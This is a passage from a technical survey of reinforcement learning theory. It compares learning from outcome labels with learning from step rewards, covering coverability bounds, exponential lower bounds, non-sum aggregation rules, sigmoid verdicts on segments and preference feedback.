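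The number of rounds matches GOLF's number of episodes, so the extra factor of $H$ comes entirely from running $H$ episodes per round. Chen and colleagues describe learning from outcomes as almost statistically equivalent to learning from step rewards when coverability is bounded. By the standards of the first section, the result establishes polynomial learnability, but not that the two settings require the same number of episodes up to logarithmic factors.

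The theorem allows only small errors in the function classes. If the best available candidates have all their values within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ of the truth, the guarantee worsens by about $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}}\,H^2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, even with the best choice of $\lambda$. For the lock with 100 steps, that is $20{,}000\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. Since the total reward is at most 1, an error of 1/20,000 makes the guarantee empty. The algorithm may do much better than this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

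### Why the learner can't fit the rewards first

A simpler design would fit the reward function to the labels, use it to fill in the missing step rewards, and then run an ordinary exploration algorithm such as GOLF. Jia and colleagues showed that this kind of conversion works offline, provided the data cover every policy the algorithm might output. Online, the fitted rewards influence which data the learner collects next, and Chen and colleagues construct an example where the learner never recovers from a bad fit.

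The example has two steps, one state per step and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The action at step 1 makes no difference. There are two candidate reward functions:

| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2, action $a$ | Step 2, action $b$ | Total with $a$ | Total with $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r^1$ (true) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| $r^2$ (false) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The best policy takes $a$ at step 2. But if the learner has only taken $b$ there, both functions predict the same total for every recorded episode, so they fit equally well, with or without noise in the labels. Suppose the fitting procedure chooses $r^2$.

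GOLF now has to choose among four candidate Q-functions. The last column gives each candidate's squared Bellman error in every episode ending in $b$, if the learner fills in the step rewards from $r^2$.

| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2, action $a$ | Step 2, action $b$ | Squared error per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^1$ (true) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| $Q^2$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
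| $Q^3$ | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| $Q^4$ | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0 |

At the start there are no data, so GOLF follows $Q^3$, which has the highest forecast, and takes $b$ at step 2. The fit returns $r^2$, and errors accumulate. The error of $Q^3$ is no larger than that of $Q^1$ or $Q^2$, so as long as either of them remains, $Q^3$ also remains and GOLF keeps following it. (Chen and colleagues print a larger error for $Q^2$ than the 0.04 that follows from their numbers, but the argument holds even if $Q^2$ and $Q^3$ tie.) Once $Q^3$ is gone, only $Q^4$ is left, which also prefers $b$. The learner therefore never tries $a$ and loses 0.01 in every episode, so for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.01 it fails even the weakest standard. This happens even though the classes satisfy both realizability and completeness.

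The joint search gets out of the trap. It can pair $Q^1$ with $r^1$, which fits every episode perfectly and forecasts 0.40. The pair $Q^4$ and $r^2$ also fits perfectly but forecasts only 0.39. $Q^3$ has a higher forecast, but its error is 0.04 per episode under either reward function, so enough data rule it out. The learner then follows $Q^1$, takes $a$ and observes a total of 0.40, which is inconsistent with $r^2$.

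The example is a worst case in two respects. If GOLF broke the tie in favor of $r^1$, it would soon discard $Q^3$ and find the right action. The example also omits the switch to a reference policy. A reference policy that takes $a$ at step 2 would have exposed $r^2$ in the first round, but one that takes $b$ would not have helped, and a learner cannot know which kind it has.

Fitting rewards first can work if the learner accounts for its uncertainty about them. Efroni and colleagues do this in the tabular case by adding a bonus for policies whose rewards are uncertain. The learner in the example fails because it treats its fitted rewards as if it had observed them. For general function classes there is no simple formula for the bonus, and the joint search accounts for the uncertainty by considering every reward function that fits the data.

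### A simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions

If every action leads to one definite next state, the Bellman equation contains no average and holds exactly along each trajectory:

$$r_h^\star(s_h,a_h) = Q_h^\star(s_h,a_h) - \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}^\star(s_{h+1},a').$$

Any candidate Q-function $f$ therefore implies a prediction of the total, and Chen and colleagues compare this prediction directly with the label:

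$$L_{\mathrm{BR}}(f) = \sum_{(\tau,Y)\in\mathcal{D}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^H \big[f_h(s_h,a_h) - \max_{a'} f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')\big] - Y\Big)^2.$$

In each round, the learner picks the $f$ that maximises $\lambda \max_a f_1(s_1,a) - L_{\mathrm{BR}}(f)$ and runs the greedy policy of $f$ once. The algorithm doesn't need a reward class, helper class or reference policy.

It also doesn't require completeness, because transitions add no noise that the learner would have to subtract. The only noise is in the label $Y$. This noise adds the same amount to every candidate's expected loss, so it doesn't affect which candidate has the smallest loss.

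This fails if transitions are random. Suppose step 1 gives no reward and leads by a fair coin flip to a good state, where the usual action gives a reward of 1, or a bad state, where every action gives 0. The true Q-function predicts a total of 1/2 after either flip, so its squared error is 1/4 in every episode. Suppose another candidate wrongly assigns a value of 1 to some untried action in the bad state. It also assigns a value of 1 to step 1. When the learner takes the usual action, this candidate correctly predicts $1 - 1 + 0 = 0$ in the bad state and 1 in the good state. Its squared error is therefore zero, lower than that of the true Q-function.

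The price of the simpler algorithm is another factor of $H$ in the guarantee:

| Algorithm | Feedback | What the classes must satisfy | Order of $n$, total in $[0,1]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLF (Xie and colleagues) | Step rewards | Completeness | $H^2 C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Joint search (Chen and colleagues) | Outcome labels | Realizability, and completeness for every candidate reward | $H^3 C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,d/\varepsilon^2$ |
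| Direct fit, deterministic transitions (Chen and colleagues) | Outcome labels | Realizability of $Q^\star$ | $H^4 C_{\mathrm{cov}}'\,d/\varepsilon^2$ |

In the last row, the starting state may be random, and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}'$ is the average of the coverabilities computed separately from each starting state. The power of $H$ is higher partly because a candidate with values in $[0,1]$ can imply a total anywhere between $-(H-1)$ and 1. The proof allows for this full range even though true totals always lie in $[0,1]$, so some of the increase may be an artefact of the analysis.

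Deterministic transitions also make coverability easy to determine. From a fixed start, every deterministic policy reaches one state-action pair at each step, so $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the largest number of different pairs that the policies in $\Pi$ reach at any one step. For text, this is the number of different beginnings that the candidate policies write. The theorem is therefore useful for language models only if the candidates are few or largely agree.

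### An exponential gap with only two steps

All the upper bounds so far depend on coverability. Step-reward learners can also succeed in large environments by using the form of the reward function. If the reward is linear in $d$ known features, for instance, a learner can estimate the $d$ coefficients and predict the reward of actions it has never tried. Chen and colleagues show in Theorem 4 that outcome labels can make this impossible.

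Their environment has two steps and known transitions. Let $\Theta$ be a set of unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, of which one, $v$, is the hidden target. At step 1 the learner picks a vector $a \in \Theta$, and this vector becomes the state at step 2. The action at step 2 has no effect. The inner product $\langle a, v\rangle$ is 1 if the learner picks the target and smaller otherwise. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x,0)$, the average step rewards are

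$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle a,v\rangle - (1-\gamma)) + \langle a,v\rangle + 1\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - \langle a,v\rangle\big].$$

Chen and colleagues choose $\Theta$ so that the inner product of any two different vectors is at most $1-\gamma$. The ReLU term is then zero unless $a = v$. $\Theta$ can contain up to $(1/(2\gamma))^{d/2}$ vectors. The paper uses $\gamma = 1/3$, which allows up to $1.5^{d/2}$ vectors, or about 640 million when $d = 100$.

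The two rewards look as follows for $\gamma = 1/3$:

| $\langle a,v\rangle$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.5$ | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1 (the target) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

A learner with step rewards can use $r_2$ to measure how close it is to the target, since $1 - 3r_2 = \langle a,v\rangle$. This inner product is linear in $v$, so without noise, 100 linearly independent vectors determine $v$ when $d = 100$. With noise, known algorithms for linear bandits need on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

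In the total, the inner products cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle a,v\rangle - (1-\gamma)\big).$$

The result is a ReLU bandit whose payoff is the same for every vector except the target $v$. A wrong guess therefore rules out only that one vector. To come within 0.1 of the best policy, the learner has to find $v$ itself, because every other vector loses $1/9 \approx 0.11$. Chen and colleagues prove that this takes a number of episodes exponential in $d$.

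The factors of $H$ in the earlier sections came mostly from noise, but this difficulty remains even with exact totals, because the learner would still have to try about half of the vectors on average. The exponential lower bound of Zhuo and colleagues relied on hiding the states, but here the learner sees every state and action and knows the transition rule.

The terms in $\langle a,v\rangle$ cancel in the total, so they contribute nothing to any policy's value, but the total also hides the information they carry about where the valuable vector is. This could not happen if both step rewards were linear, because the total would be linear too, and whatever cancelled in it would be irrelevant to choosing a policy. Here the step rewards are only *generalized* linear, meaning that each is a function of a linear expression. Each has a slope of at least $1/3$ in absolute value, so either one would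 be easy to learn from separately, but their sum has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

The cancellation has to be nearly exact. If $r_2$ contained $0.9\langle a,v\rangle$ instead of $\langle a,v\rangle$, the total would still rise slightly towards the target, by a tenth as much as $r_2$ falls in the original example. A learner could detect this slope with roughly 100 times as many episodes as it would need for a slope the size of $r_2$'s, which is still polynomial in $d$. The theorem therefore proves that no general guarantee can follow from the form of the step rewards alone, but it is not evidence that typical tasks behave like this.

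### Why the two theorems agree

Outcome labels increase the number of episodes needed by a factor of $H$ in Theorem 1, and by an exponential factor in the two-step problem of Theorem 4. The theorems are consistent because the two-step problem has large coverability. Step 1 has one state, and for every vector in $\Theta$ some policy picks that vector with certainty. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is therefore at least the number of vectors, which is exponential in $d$, so Theorem 1 guarantees success only after exponentially many episodes.

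| What keeps the problem manageable | Step rewards | Outcome labels |
|---|---|---|
| An environment with small $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ | $H^2C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,d/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Only the form of the reward (Theorem 4) | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | At least exponential in $d$ |

In the first row, there are few places to go, so the learner can visit them all and see what total each one leads to. This works for any reward function in the learner's class. In the second row, there are too many places to visit, so the learner has to infer most of their rewards from a few. That inference works for individual step rewards but not for their sum. GOLF's coverability bound is also exponential for this problem. Step rewards are better here because they allow a different argument, based on the form of the reward, which is lost when the rewards are summed.

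Theorems about linear rewards, such as those of Efroni and colleagues, belong to neither row. They rely on the form of the reward, but a sum of linear functions is also linear.

### Computation and the remaining factor of H

It is unclear whether the extra factor of $H$ in Theorem 1 is necessary. Ren and Xie's lower bound on the chain gives a partial answer, since it also applies to online learners, as an earlier section showed. With the total reward in $[0,1]$, their $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ becomes $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. On the chain, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is 2 and each step has only two candidate reward functions, so Theorem 1 gives $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithms. The true sample complexity for this example lies between the two. An algorithm that learned as much from one episode per round as the present one learns from $H$ episodes would close the gap.

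Computing time is the larger practical obstacle. The joint search is so slow mainly because it covers all candidates at once, which GOLF also does without outcome labels. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) reports that, even with step rewards, nobody knows of computationally efficient algorithms for the broad families of problems that statistical theory can handle.

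Recent progress has come from linear models. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) studies a setting where an adversary chooses the losses and the learner sees only their total. A policy's expected loss is linear in the average features it visits, so the task is again a linear bandit. But the transitions are unknown, so the learner doesn't know which feature averages are achievable. An older method listed a huge number of policies and estimated the average features of each. The new algorithm keeps a region that contains all achievable averages and proposes points inside it. For each point, it either builds a mixture of policies whose average features are close to that point, or cuts off a part of the region that no policy can reach.

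This takes polynomial time, and the regret is about $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt n$ for step losses in $[0,1]$. The corresponding number of episodes is $d^{10}H^9/\varepsilon^2$, which is $10^{19}$ for $d = H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The result shows that efficient computation is possible in principle, but the bound is far too large to guide practice.

The rates are much better when rewards are random and the learner knows the transitions. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the work of Du and colleagues from tables to linear models and proves a regret of $d\sqrt{Hn}$, with a matching lower bound. The rate is the same whether the learner sees one total per episode or many partial sums. Totals therefore meet the strictest standard here, although the reward function has to be the same at every step. For unknown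 transitions, the paper gives a computationally efficient algorithm with regret of about $d^{5/2}H^2\sqrt n$.

The efficient algorithms in both papers depend on linearity, which lets the learner replace a search over functions with operations on vectors and matrices. For the general function classes of Theorem 1, both the factor of $H$ and the computation required for the joint search might be reducible, but these questions appear to be open as of late 2026.

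## Outcomes that are not sums: success, failure and preference

So far, the outcome has been the sum of the step rewards, sometimes with noise, but many outcomes are not sums. One false step makes a proof invalid, however good the other steps are, and a person comparing two answers may not give a number.

The aggregation rule $\sigma$ is the function that turns the $H$ step rewards into the outcome. For a candidate reward function $r$, write

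$$R(\tau;r) = \sigma\big(r_1(s_1,a_1),\dots,r_H(s_H,a_H)\big).$$

Ren and Xie study a setting where the learner knows $\sigma$ but not the rewards. The label averages to $R(\tau;r^\star)$, and a policy's value $J(\pi)$ is now its average outcome instead of its average total. Rules differ in what an outcome leaves open about the single steps:

| Rule | Outcome | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
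| Sum | $r_1+\dots+r_H$ | At which steps the reward came |
| All steps succeed | $r_1 r_2\cdots r_H$, each 0 or 1 | After a failure, which steps failed and how many |
| At least one step succeeds | $1-(1-r_1)\cdots(1-r_H)$, each 0 or 1 | After a success, which steps succeeded and how many |
| Game over | Sum up to and including the first reward of zero or less | Whether and when the run stopped early |
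| Best step | $\max(r_1,\dots,r_H)$ | Everything about the other steps |

In Ren and Xie's ten-step example of the game-over rule, one run receives rewards of 1, 1 and −1 and ends at step 3, while another receives 0.1 at every step. Both runs are labelled with an outcome of 1, although the first failed badly and the second made steady progress.

Regression relies on the fact that changing one action in the chain changes a summed outcome by the same amount whatever the other actions are. Under the other rules, the effect of one action depends on the rest of the trajectory and can be zero for nearly all trajectories.

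### When every step must succeed

Theorem 5 of Ren and Xie shows how bad this can get. They reuse the chain with the hidden string $\theta$, but now the right action has reward 1, the wrong one has reward 0, and the outcome is the product of the rewards. The label is therefore noiseless, and equals 1 if the whole action sequence matches $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The data collector picks both actions with equal probability at every step, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)$ is only 2.

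For $H = 20$ there are $2^{20}$ sequences, so about one episode in a million succeeds. All the others have the label 0, whether they contain one mistake or twenty. If each action had its own reward, a single episode would be enough to find $\theta$, because every 0 would mark a wrong action with only one alternative.

The proof compares two possible strings, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. If the records contain neither string, every label is 0 in both environments and the learner can't tell them apart. A random episode matches one of the two strings with probability $2\cdot 2^{-H}$, so $n$ episodes contain a match with probability at most $n\,2^{1-H}$.

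It remains to show that a learner who can't tell them apart loses a lot. On the chain, the value of a policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$J_\theta(\hat\pi) = \prod_{h=1}^H \hat\pi_h(\theta_h \mid s_h).$$

Take the string of actions that $\hat\pi$ considers most likely. If it differs from $\theta$ at some step, then $\hat\pi$ takes the right action there with probability at most 1/2. The whole product is then at most 1/2, while the best policy has value 1. Since the string can't equal both $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the policy loses at least 1/2 in one of the two environments, or at least 1/4 on average. Together with the first step this gives

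$$\sup_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_\theta(\pi^\star) - J_\theta(\hat\pi)\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac14\big(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\big).$$

For $H = 20$ and 262,144 episodes, the right side is still 1/8. In general a learner needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes to get below 1/8, so the problem fails the polynomial standard.

Regression doesn't help because the records contain only an exponentially small signal about each action. With a sum, correcting one action raised the average label by $\Delta$. Here, correcting the action at step 1 raises the success rate from zero to about two in a million.

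An online learner would do no better, because each failed attempt rules out only one sequence. It would need about half a million attempts on average. The combination lock of Zhuo and colleagues was this hard only for a learner that couldn't see the states. Here the learner sees every state, but the state is just the step number.

The result depends heavily on the data being random. If the collector took the right action 95% of the time, 36% of its 20-step episodes would succeed, and the learner could copy one of the successful episodes.

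### Success as a last-step reward

Theorem 5 doesn't contradict the guarantee for OPAC, which needs only polynomially many episodes when $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)$ is 2. That guarantee applies to outcomes that are sums, and the all-success outcome isn't a sum if the state is only the step number. The outcome becomes a sum if we change the description of the state.

Let the state be the list of all earlier actions. Every reward is 0 until the last step, where it is 1 if the list with the last action added equals $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. The total reward equals the outcome, so the theory of sums applies. The learner's class $\mathcal{R}$ has one candidate for each string, so $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is only $H\log 2$, and the size of the class isn't an obstacle either.

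As the section on coverage showed, listing all earlier actions in the state raises $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)$ on the chain from 2 to $2^H$, so OPAC's guarantee also becomes exponential. The task and the records stay the same, but the difficulty moves from the aggregation rule to coverage.

This rewriting works for every rule, because every outcome is a function of the whole trajectory. Assuming that the outcome is a sum therefore doesn't exclude any task, as long as the state can contain enough history. It still matters how much history the state needs and how that affects coverage. For example, the bonus for matching actions at steps 1 and 2, from the section on coverage, needed one earlier action in the state, and the coefficient only doubled.

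A short summary of the history doesn't always keep coverage low. For the all-success rule, one bit is enough to record whether every action so far was right. But a random collector reaches the last step with no wrong actions and then takes the right action with probability $2^{-H}$, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)$ is $2^H$ even with this bit in the state. The learner also can't compute the bit without knowing $\theta$.

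### Two coefficients for lost information

Ren and Xie introduce two coefficients to separate manageable rules from hopeless ones. The first, the reward process coefficient, measures how much information about the step rewards the outcome loses:

$$\kappa_\mu(\sigma) = \sup_{r\ne r'} \frac{\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_h-r'_h)^2(s_h,a_h)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2\big]}.$$

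The numerator measures how much two candidate reward functions differ step by step, and the denominator measures how much their predicted outcomes differ on the recorded data. If $\kappa$ is large, some pair of candidates differs a lot step by step but predicts nearly the same outcomes on that data.

The second coefficient concerns planning. Many rules can be built up from the last step backwards as $R_h = \sigma_h(r_h, R_{h+1})$, starting from a fixed number at the end. For a sum, $\sigma_h(u,v) = u+v$ and the fixed number is 0. For the all-success rule, $\sigma_h(u,v) = uv$ and the number is 1. To compute the one-step backup $\mathcal{T}_r^\pi f$ for a state and action, one first averages $f_{h+1}$ over the next state and the policy's action there. If $\bar v$ is this average, the backup is $\sigma_h(r_h, \bar v)$. The Bellman inverse coefficient is

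$$\chi_\mu(\sigma) = \sup_{\pi,f,\,r\ne r'} \frac{\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_h-r'_h)^2(s_h,a_h)\big]}{\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\big((\mathcal{T}_r^\pi f)_h-(\mathcal{T}_{r'}^\pi f)_h\big)^2(s_h,a_h)\big]}.$$

If $\chi$ is large, two different reward functions can produce nearly the same backups, so a small Bellman error says little about the rewards.

We can compute both on the chain. Suppose first that the outcome is a sum and that two hidden strings differ at $k$ steps. The rewards differ by $\Delta$ at each of these steps, so the numerator is $k\Delta^2$. With random actions, the difference between the totals is a sum of $k$ independent terms, each $+\Delta$ or $-\Delta$ with equal probability. The average square of this sum is also $k\Delta^2$, so $\kappa = 1$. When the outcome is a sum, $\chi$ is always 1, because subtracting one backup from the other cancels the value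 of the later steps.

For the all-success rule the numerator is $k$. The two outcomes differ only on the sequences $\theta$ and $\theta'$, so the denominator is $2\cdot 2^{-H}$ and the ratio is $k\,2^{H-1}$. The largest value is at $k = H$:

$$\kappa = H\,2^{H-1}.$$

In the backup, the all-success rule multiplies a difference in reward by the probability of completing the remaining steps. If the policy acts at random, this probability is $2^{-(H-1)}$ after step 1. Two reward functions that differ only at step 1 then give a ratio of $4^{H-1}$. If the policy is certain to fail later, the probability is zero and $\chi$ is infinite.

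The third row of the next table is for a modified task in which a right action always succeeds and a wrong action succeeds 95% of the time. The rule is still a product, but $r_h$ is now the probability that step $h$ succeeds. The candidates $f$ for $\chi$ in this row are the Q-functions of the chain's policies.

| Chain with $H = 20$ and random data | $\kappa$ | $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 |
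| All steps succeed, wrong actions always fail | about $10^7$ | at least $2.7\times10^{11}$ |
| All steps succeed, wrong actions succeed 95% of the time | 2.6 | about 7 |

A random episode in the third row succeeds about 60% of the time, and correcting one action raises this by about three percentage points. With around 9,000 episodes, that difference would be three times its standard error. A product is therefore hard to learn from when success is so rare that a single action has almost no effect on the average outcome, not simply because it is a product.

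### What a large κ does and doesn't mean

Ren and Xie prove that least squares can recover the step rewards with a total squared error of order

$$\frac{\kappa\, V_{\max}^2 \log|\mathcal{R}|}{n},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible outcome. They also prove a lower bound. If the noise in the label is of size $V_{\max}$, then telling apart two reward functions whose squared difference is $D^2$ takes on the order of $V_{\max}^2\kappa_{r,r'}/D^2$ episodes, where $\kappa_{r,r'}$ is the ratio for that pair. So $\kappa$ is the right measure for recovering step rewards.

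But finding a good policy can be much easier than recovering the rewards. When outcomes are sums, two different reward functions can give the same total on every trajectory, as in the regression on the chain. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains two such functions, the denominator is zero and $\kappa$ is infinite, although either function would be enough to choose a policy. Ren and Xie note that for sums the change-of-measure lemma gives a bound like the one for $\kappa = 1$, so their theory of sums avoids this problem.

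The rule "at least one step succeeds" is a more extreme example. On the chain, only the sequence with every action wrong has outcome 0, so the same calculation gives $\kappa = H\,2^{H-1}$ again. But a policy that picks actions at random succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-H}$, so there is almost nothing to learn. A large $\kappa$ is therefore a warning that the task may be hard, not proof that it is.

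### A guarantee for rules other than sums

Theorem 6 of Ren and Xie gives a positive result. Besides realizability and completeness under every candidate reward, it requires four properties of the rule:

- The rule is affine in the value of the later steps, so $\sigma_h(u,v) = a_h(u)\,v + b_h(u)$.
- The multiplier $a_h(u)$ lies between 0 and 1.
- When the reward changes by some amount, $a_h$ and $b_h$ change by at most $L$ times that amount.
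- For every candidate Q-function and every policy, some reward would make the candidate satisfy the Bellman equation exactly.

The first property lets the learner average over random next states before it applies the rule. Without this property, the average outcome of the later steps isn't enough for planning. The best-step rule lacks it. The game-over rule has it but lacks the third property, because its multiplier jumps from 0 to 1 as the reward passes zero.

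Under the first two properties, earlier events can only multiply the later outcome by a nonnegative number and add a constant. Neither operation can change which action is best now, so some best policy depends only on the current state.

The algorithm is OPAC with three changes. It fits $R(\tau;r)$ to the labels instead of the sum, uses the new backup, and multiplies the advantage at step $h$ by $a_1(r_1)\cdots a_{h-1}(r_{h-1})$. For the all-success rule, this weight is 1 while every step so far has succeeded under the guessed rewards and 0 after a failure. If the function classes contain what they should and the algorithm runs for enough rounds, its loss is of order

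$$V_{\max}^2 L\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_\mu(\sigma)\,H^2\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\chi_\mu(\sigma)\,H^4}{n}}\right)$$

up to logarithms. The number of episodes is therefore polynomial whenever $\kappa$, $\chi$ and the other quantities are.

The bound is loose, as the case of an ordinary sum shows. With step rewards in $[0,1]$, $V_{\max} = H$ and $L = 1$. Even with $\kappa = \chi = 1$, the theorem requires about $(H^6 C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star) + H^8)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while OPAC's guarantee for sums requires $H^4 C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)/\varepsilon^2$.

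The fourth property is also harder to satisfy than it looks. On the all-success chain, $Q^\star$ gives the right action at step 1 a value of 1. For a policy that is certain to fail at step 2, the later steps are worth 0 under $Q^\star$, and no reward multiplied by 0 equals 1. If wrong actions succeed 95% of the time, the reward would have to be 1/0.95, which would make the multiplier slightly greater than 1 and break the second property. So if the learner considers all policies, the theorem doesn't strictly cover even the easy product in the table. Ren and Xie say that their conditions don't fully characterise which outcomes are learnable.

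### Yes-or-no verdicts and the flat ends of the sigmoid

Some labels depend only on the total but measure it very unevenly. The usual model of a person's yes-or-no verdict uses the sigmoid function

$$\mathrm{sig}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If a trajectory has the total reward $x$, the verdict is "yes" with probability $\mathrm{sig}(x)$. The slope of this function determines how informative the verdict is:

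$$\mathrm{sig}'(x) = \frac{1}{e^{x}+e^{-x}+2}.$$

The slope $\mathrm{sig}'(x)$ is 1/4 at $x = 0$ and shrinks roughly like $e^{-|x|}$ in both directions. Where the curve is flat, a higher total barely changes the chance of a "yes". By a standard calculation, estimating $x$ with a standard error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(\mathrm{sig}'(x)\,\varepsilon^2)$ verdicts on trajectories with that total.

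| Total $x$ | Chance of "yes" | Slope | Verdicts needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

The sigmoid's flat ends increase the number of labels needed by an exponential factor. Having only two possible labels does not by itself cause this. The label in the lower bound for sums is also binary, either 0 or $H$, but the probability of $H$ rises linearly with the total, with slope $1/H$ everywhere, so the number of labels grows only by factors of $H$. A noisy sum also avoids the exponential factor, because the number of labels needed depends on the noise and not on where the total lies.

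The goal is also a choice. Chatterji and colleagues (2021) seek the policy with the highest probability of a "yes", that is, the highest average of $\mathrm{sig}(x)$. Du and colleagues point out that the best policy for this goal may have to depend on history.

Suppose the learner randomly receives a reward of −4 or 4 at the start and reaches the same state either way. It can then take a safe reward of 0.5 or gamble on −4 or 4 with equal odds. After a start of −4, the safe action leads to a "yes" 3% of the time and the gamble 25% of the time. After a start of 4, the figures are 99% and 75%. The learner should therefore gamble when it is behind and play safe when it is ahead, even though the state is the same. The argument that the past doesn't matter fails here because the sigmoid of a sum isn't affine in the value of the later steps.

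Du and colleagues therefore keep the expected total as the goal and use the verdicts only as evidence about the rewards. With this goal, the safe action in the example is always better. The goal also allows ordinary planning, and their algorithm's regret grows as $\sqrt n$. They report that the earlier algorithms were either computationally inefficient or had regret of order $n^{2/3}$, though the two kinds of regret are defined by different goals and aren't directly comparable.

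### Verdicts on segments

If one verdict on a long trajectory falls on a flat part of the curve, verdicts on shorter pieces may not. In a second version of their segment model, Du and colleagues let the learner see one verdict, instead of a sum, for each of the $m$ segments. Step rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, so a segment's total is at most $Hr_{\max}/m$ in size. Their regret bound contains the factor

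$$\exp\Big(\frac{Hr_{\max}}{2m}\Big).$$

This is the square root of the inverse slope at the far end, up to a constant. The number of episodes grows with the square of the regret factor, and so like $\exp(Hr_{\max}/m)$. With $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, this exponential is about $5\times10^{21}$ for one segment and 148 for ten.

The factor is unavoidable in the worst case. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound for tables with almost the same exponent, and Liu and colleagues, in their work on segments in linear models, prove one of order

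$$\exp\Big(\frac{Hr_{\max}}{2m}\Big)\, d\,\sqrt{mn}$$

when $r_{\max}$ is at least 1/2 and $n$ is large enough. In the hard problems behind both bounds, every reasonable policy has a total close to the maximum. All segments then get a "yes" almost every time, and the learner has to tell an excellent policy from a slightly worse one by counting extremely rare rejections. For sums, by contrast, the same two papers find that the number of segments hardly matters.

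More segments don't help forever, however. Suppose a policy earns the maximum total of 50 in the example above, and the learner estimates this total by adding up its estimates for the segments. Applying the formula for verdicts to each segment gives the following numbers:

| Segments $m$ | Total per segment | Episodes for a standard error of 1 in the whole total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $5\times10^{21}$ |
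| 5 | 10 | 110,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,500 |
| 25 | 2 | 240 |
| 50 | 1 | 250 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 430 |

Once every segment is on the steep part of the curve, cutting further barely increases the slope, and each additional verdict adds its own noise. The lower bound of Liu and colleagues behaves similarly, since $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)\sqrt m$ is smallest at $m = Hr_{\max}$, which is 50 here. More verdicts can be worse because the verdicts on two halves don't determine the verdict on the whole.

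Du and colleagues simulated a problem with nine states, five actions and the same $H$ and $r_{\max}$ for 30,000 episodes. Regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose, in the direction the theory predicts. But the experiment can't confirm the exponential rate for very few segments. Regret is at most 100 per episode, so the total can't exceed 3 million, and the lower bound for one segment applies only after more than $e^{50}$ episodes.

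Liu and colleagues also ask whether a learner can gain by choosing the cuts after seeing the trajectory. In their regret bound, equal lengths are best, because the inverse slope grows so fast that one long segment adds more to the bound than several short ones remove. For two segments with totals of 10 each, the inverse slopes add up to about 44,000, compared with about 3.3 million for totals of 5 and 15. The bound assumes that every step could carry the maximum reward. If rewards were known to be concentrated in one part of the episode, the same reasoning would favor cutting that part more finely.

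### Preferences between trajectories

A comparison asks the rater which of two trajectories is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which is standard for such data, assumes that the rater prefers $\tau^+$ to $\tau^-$ with probability

$$\mathrm{sig}\Big(\gamma\,\big[R(\tau^+;r^\star) - R(\tau^-;r^\star)\big]\Big),$$

where $R$ is again the total reward. The number $\gamma$ measures how sharply the rater distinguishes. With $\gamma = 1$, a trajectory that is better by 1 wins 73% of the comparisons.

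Comparisons can never show the level of the totals, because adding the same amount to both changes nothing. This does no harm, since it doesn't affect which policy is best. Ren and Xie accordingly adapt the change-of-measure lemma so that it ignores a constant error. If $f(\tau)$ is the error of the fitted total, they show that

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)]\big)^2 \le H\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu\big(f(\tau)\big).$$

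The left side measures how wrong the learner is about the advantage of $\pi$ over the data collector, and comparisons contain information about the variance on the right. With comparisons, OPAC fits the reward using the logistic loss instead of the squared error, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

With exact function classes and enough rounds, the main part of their guarantee is

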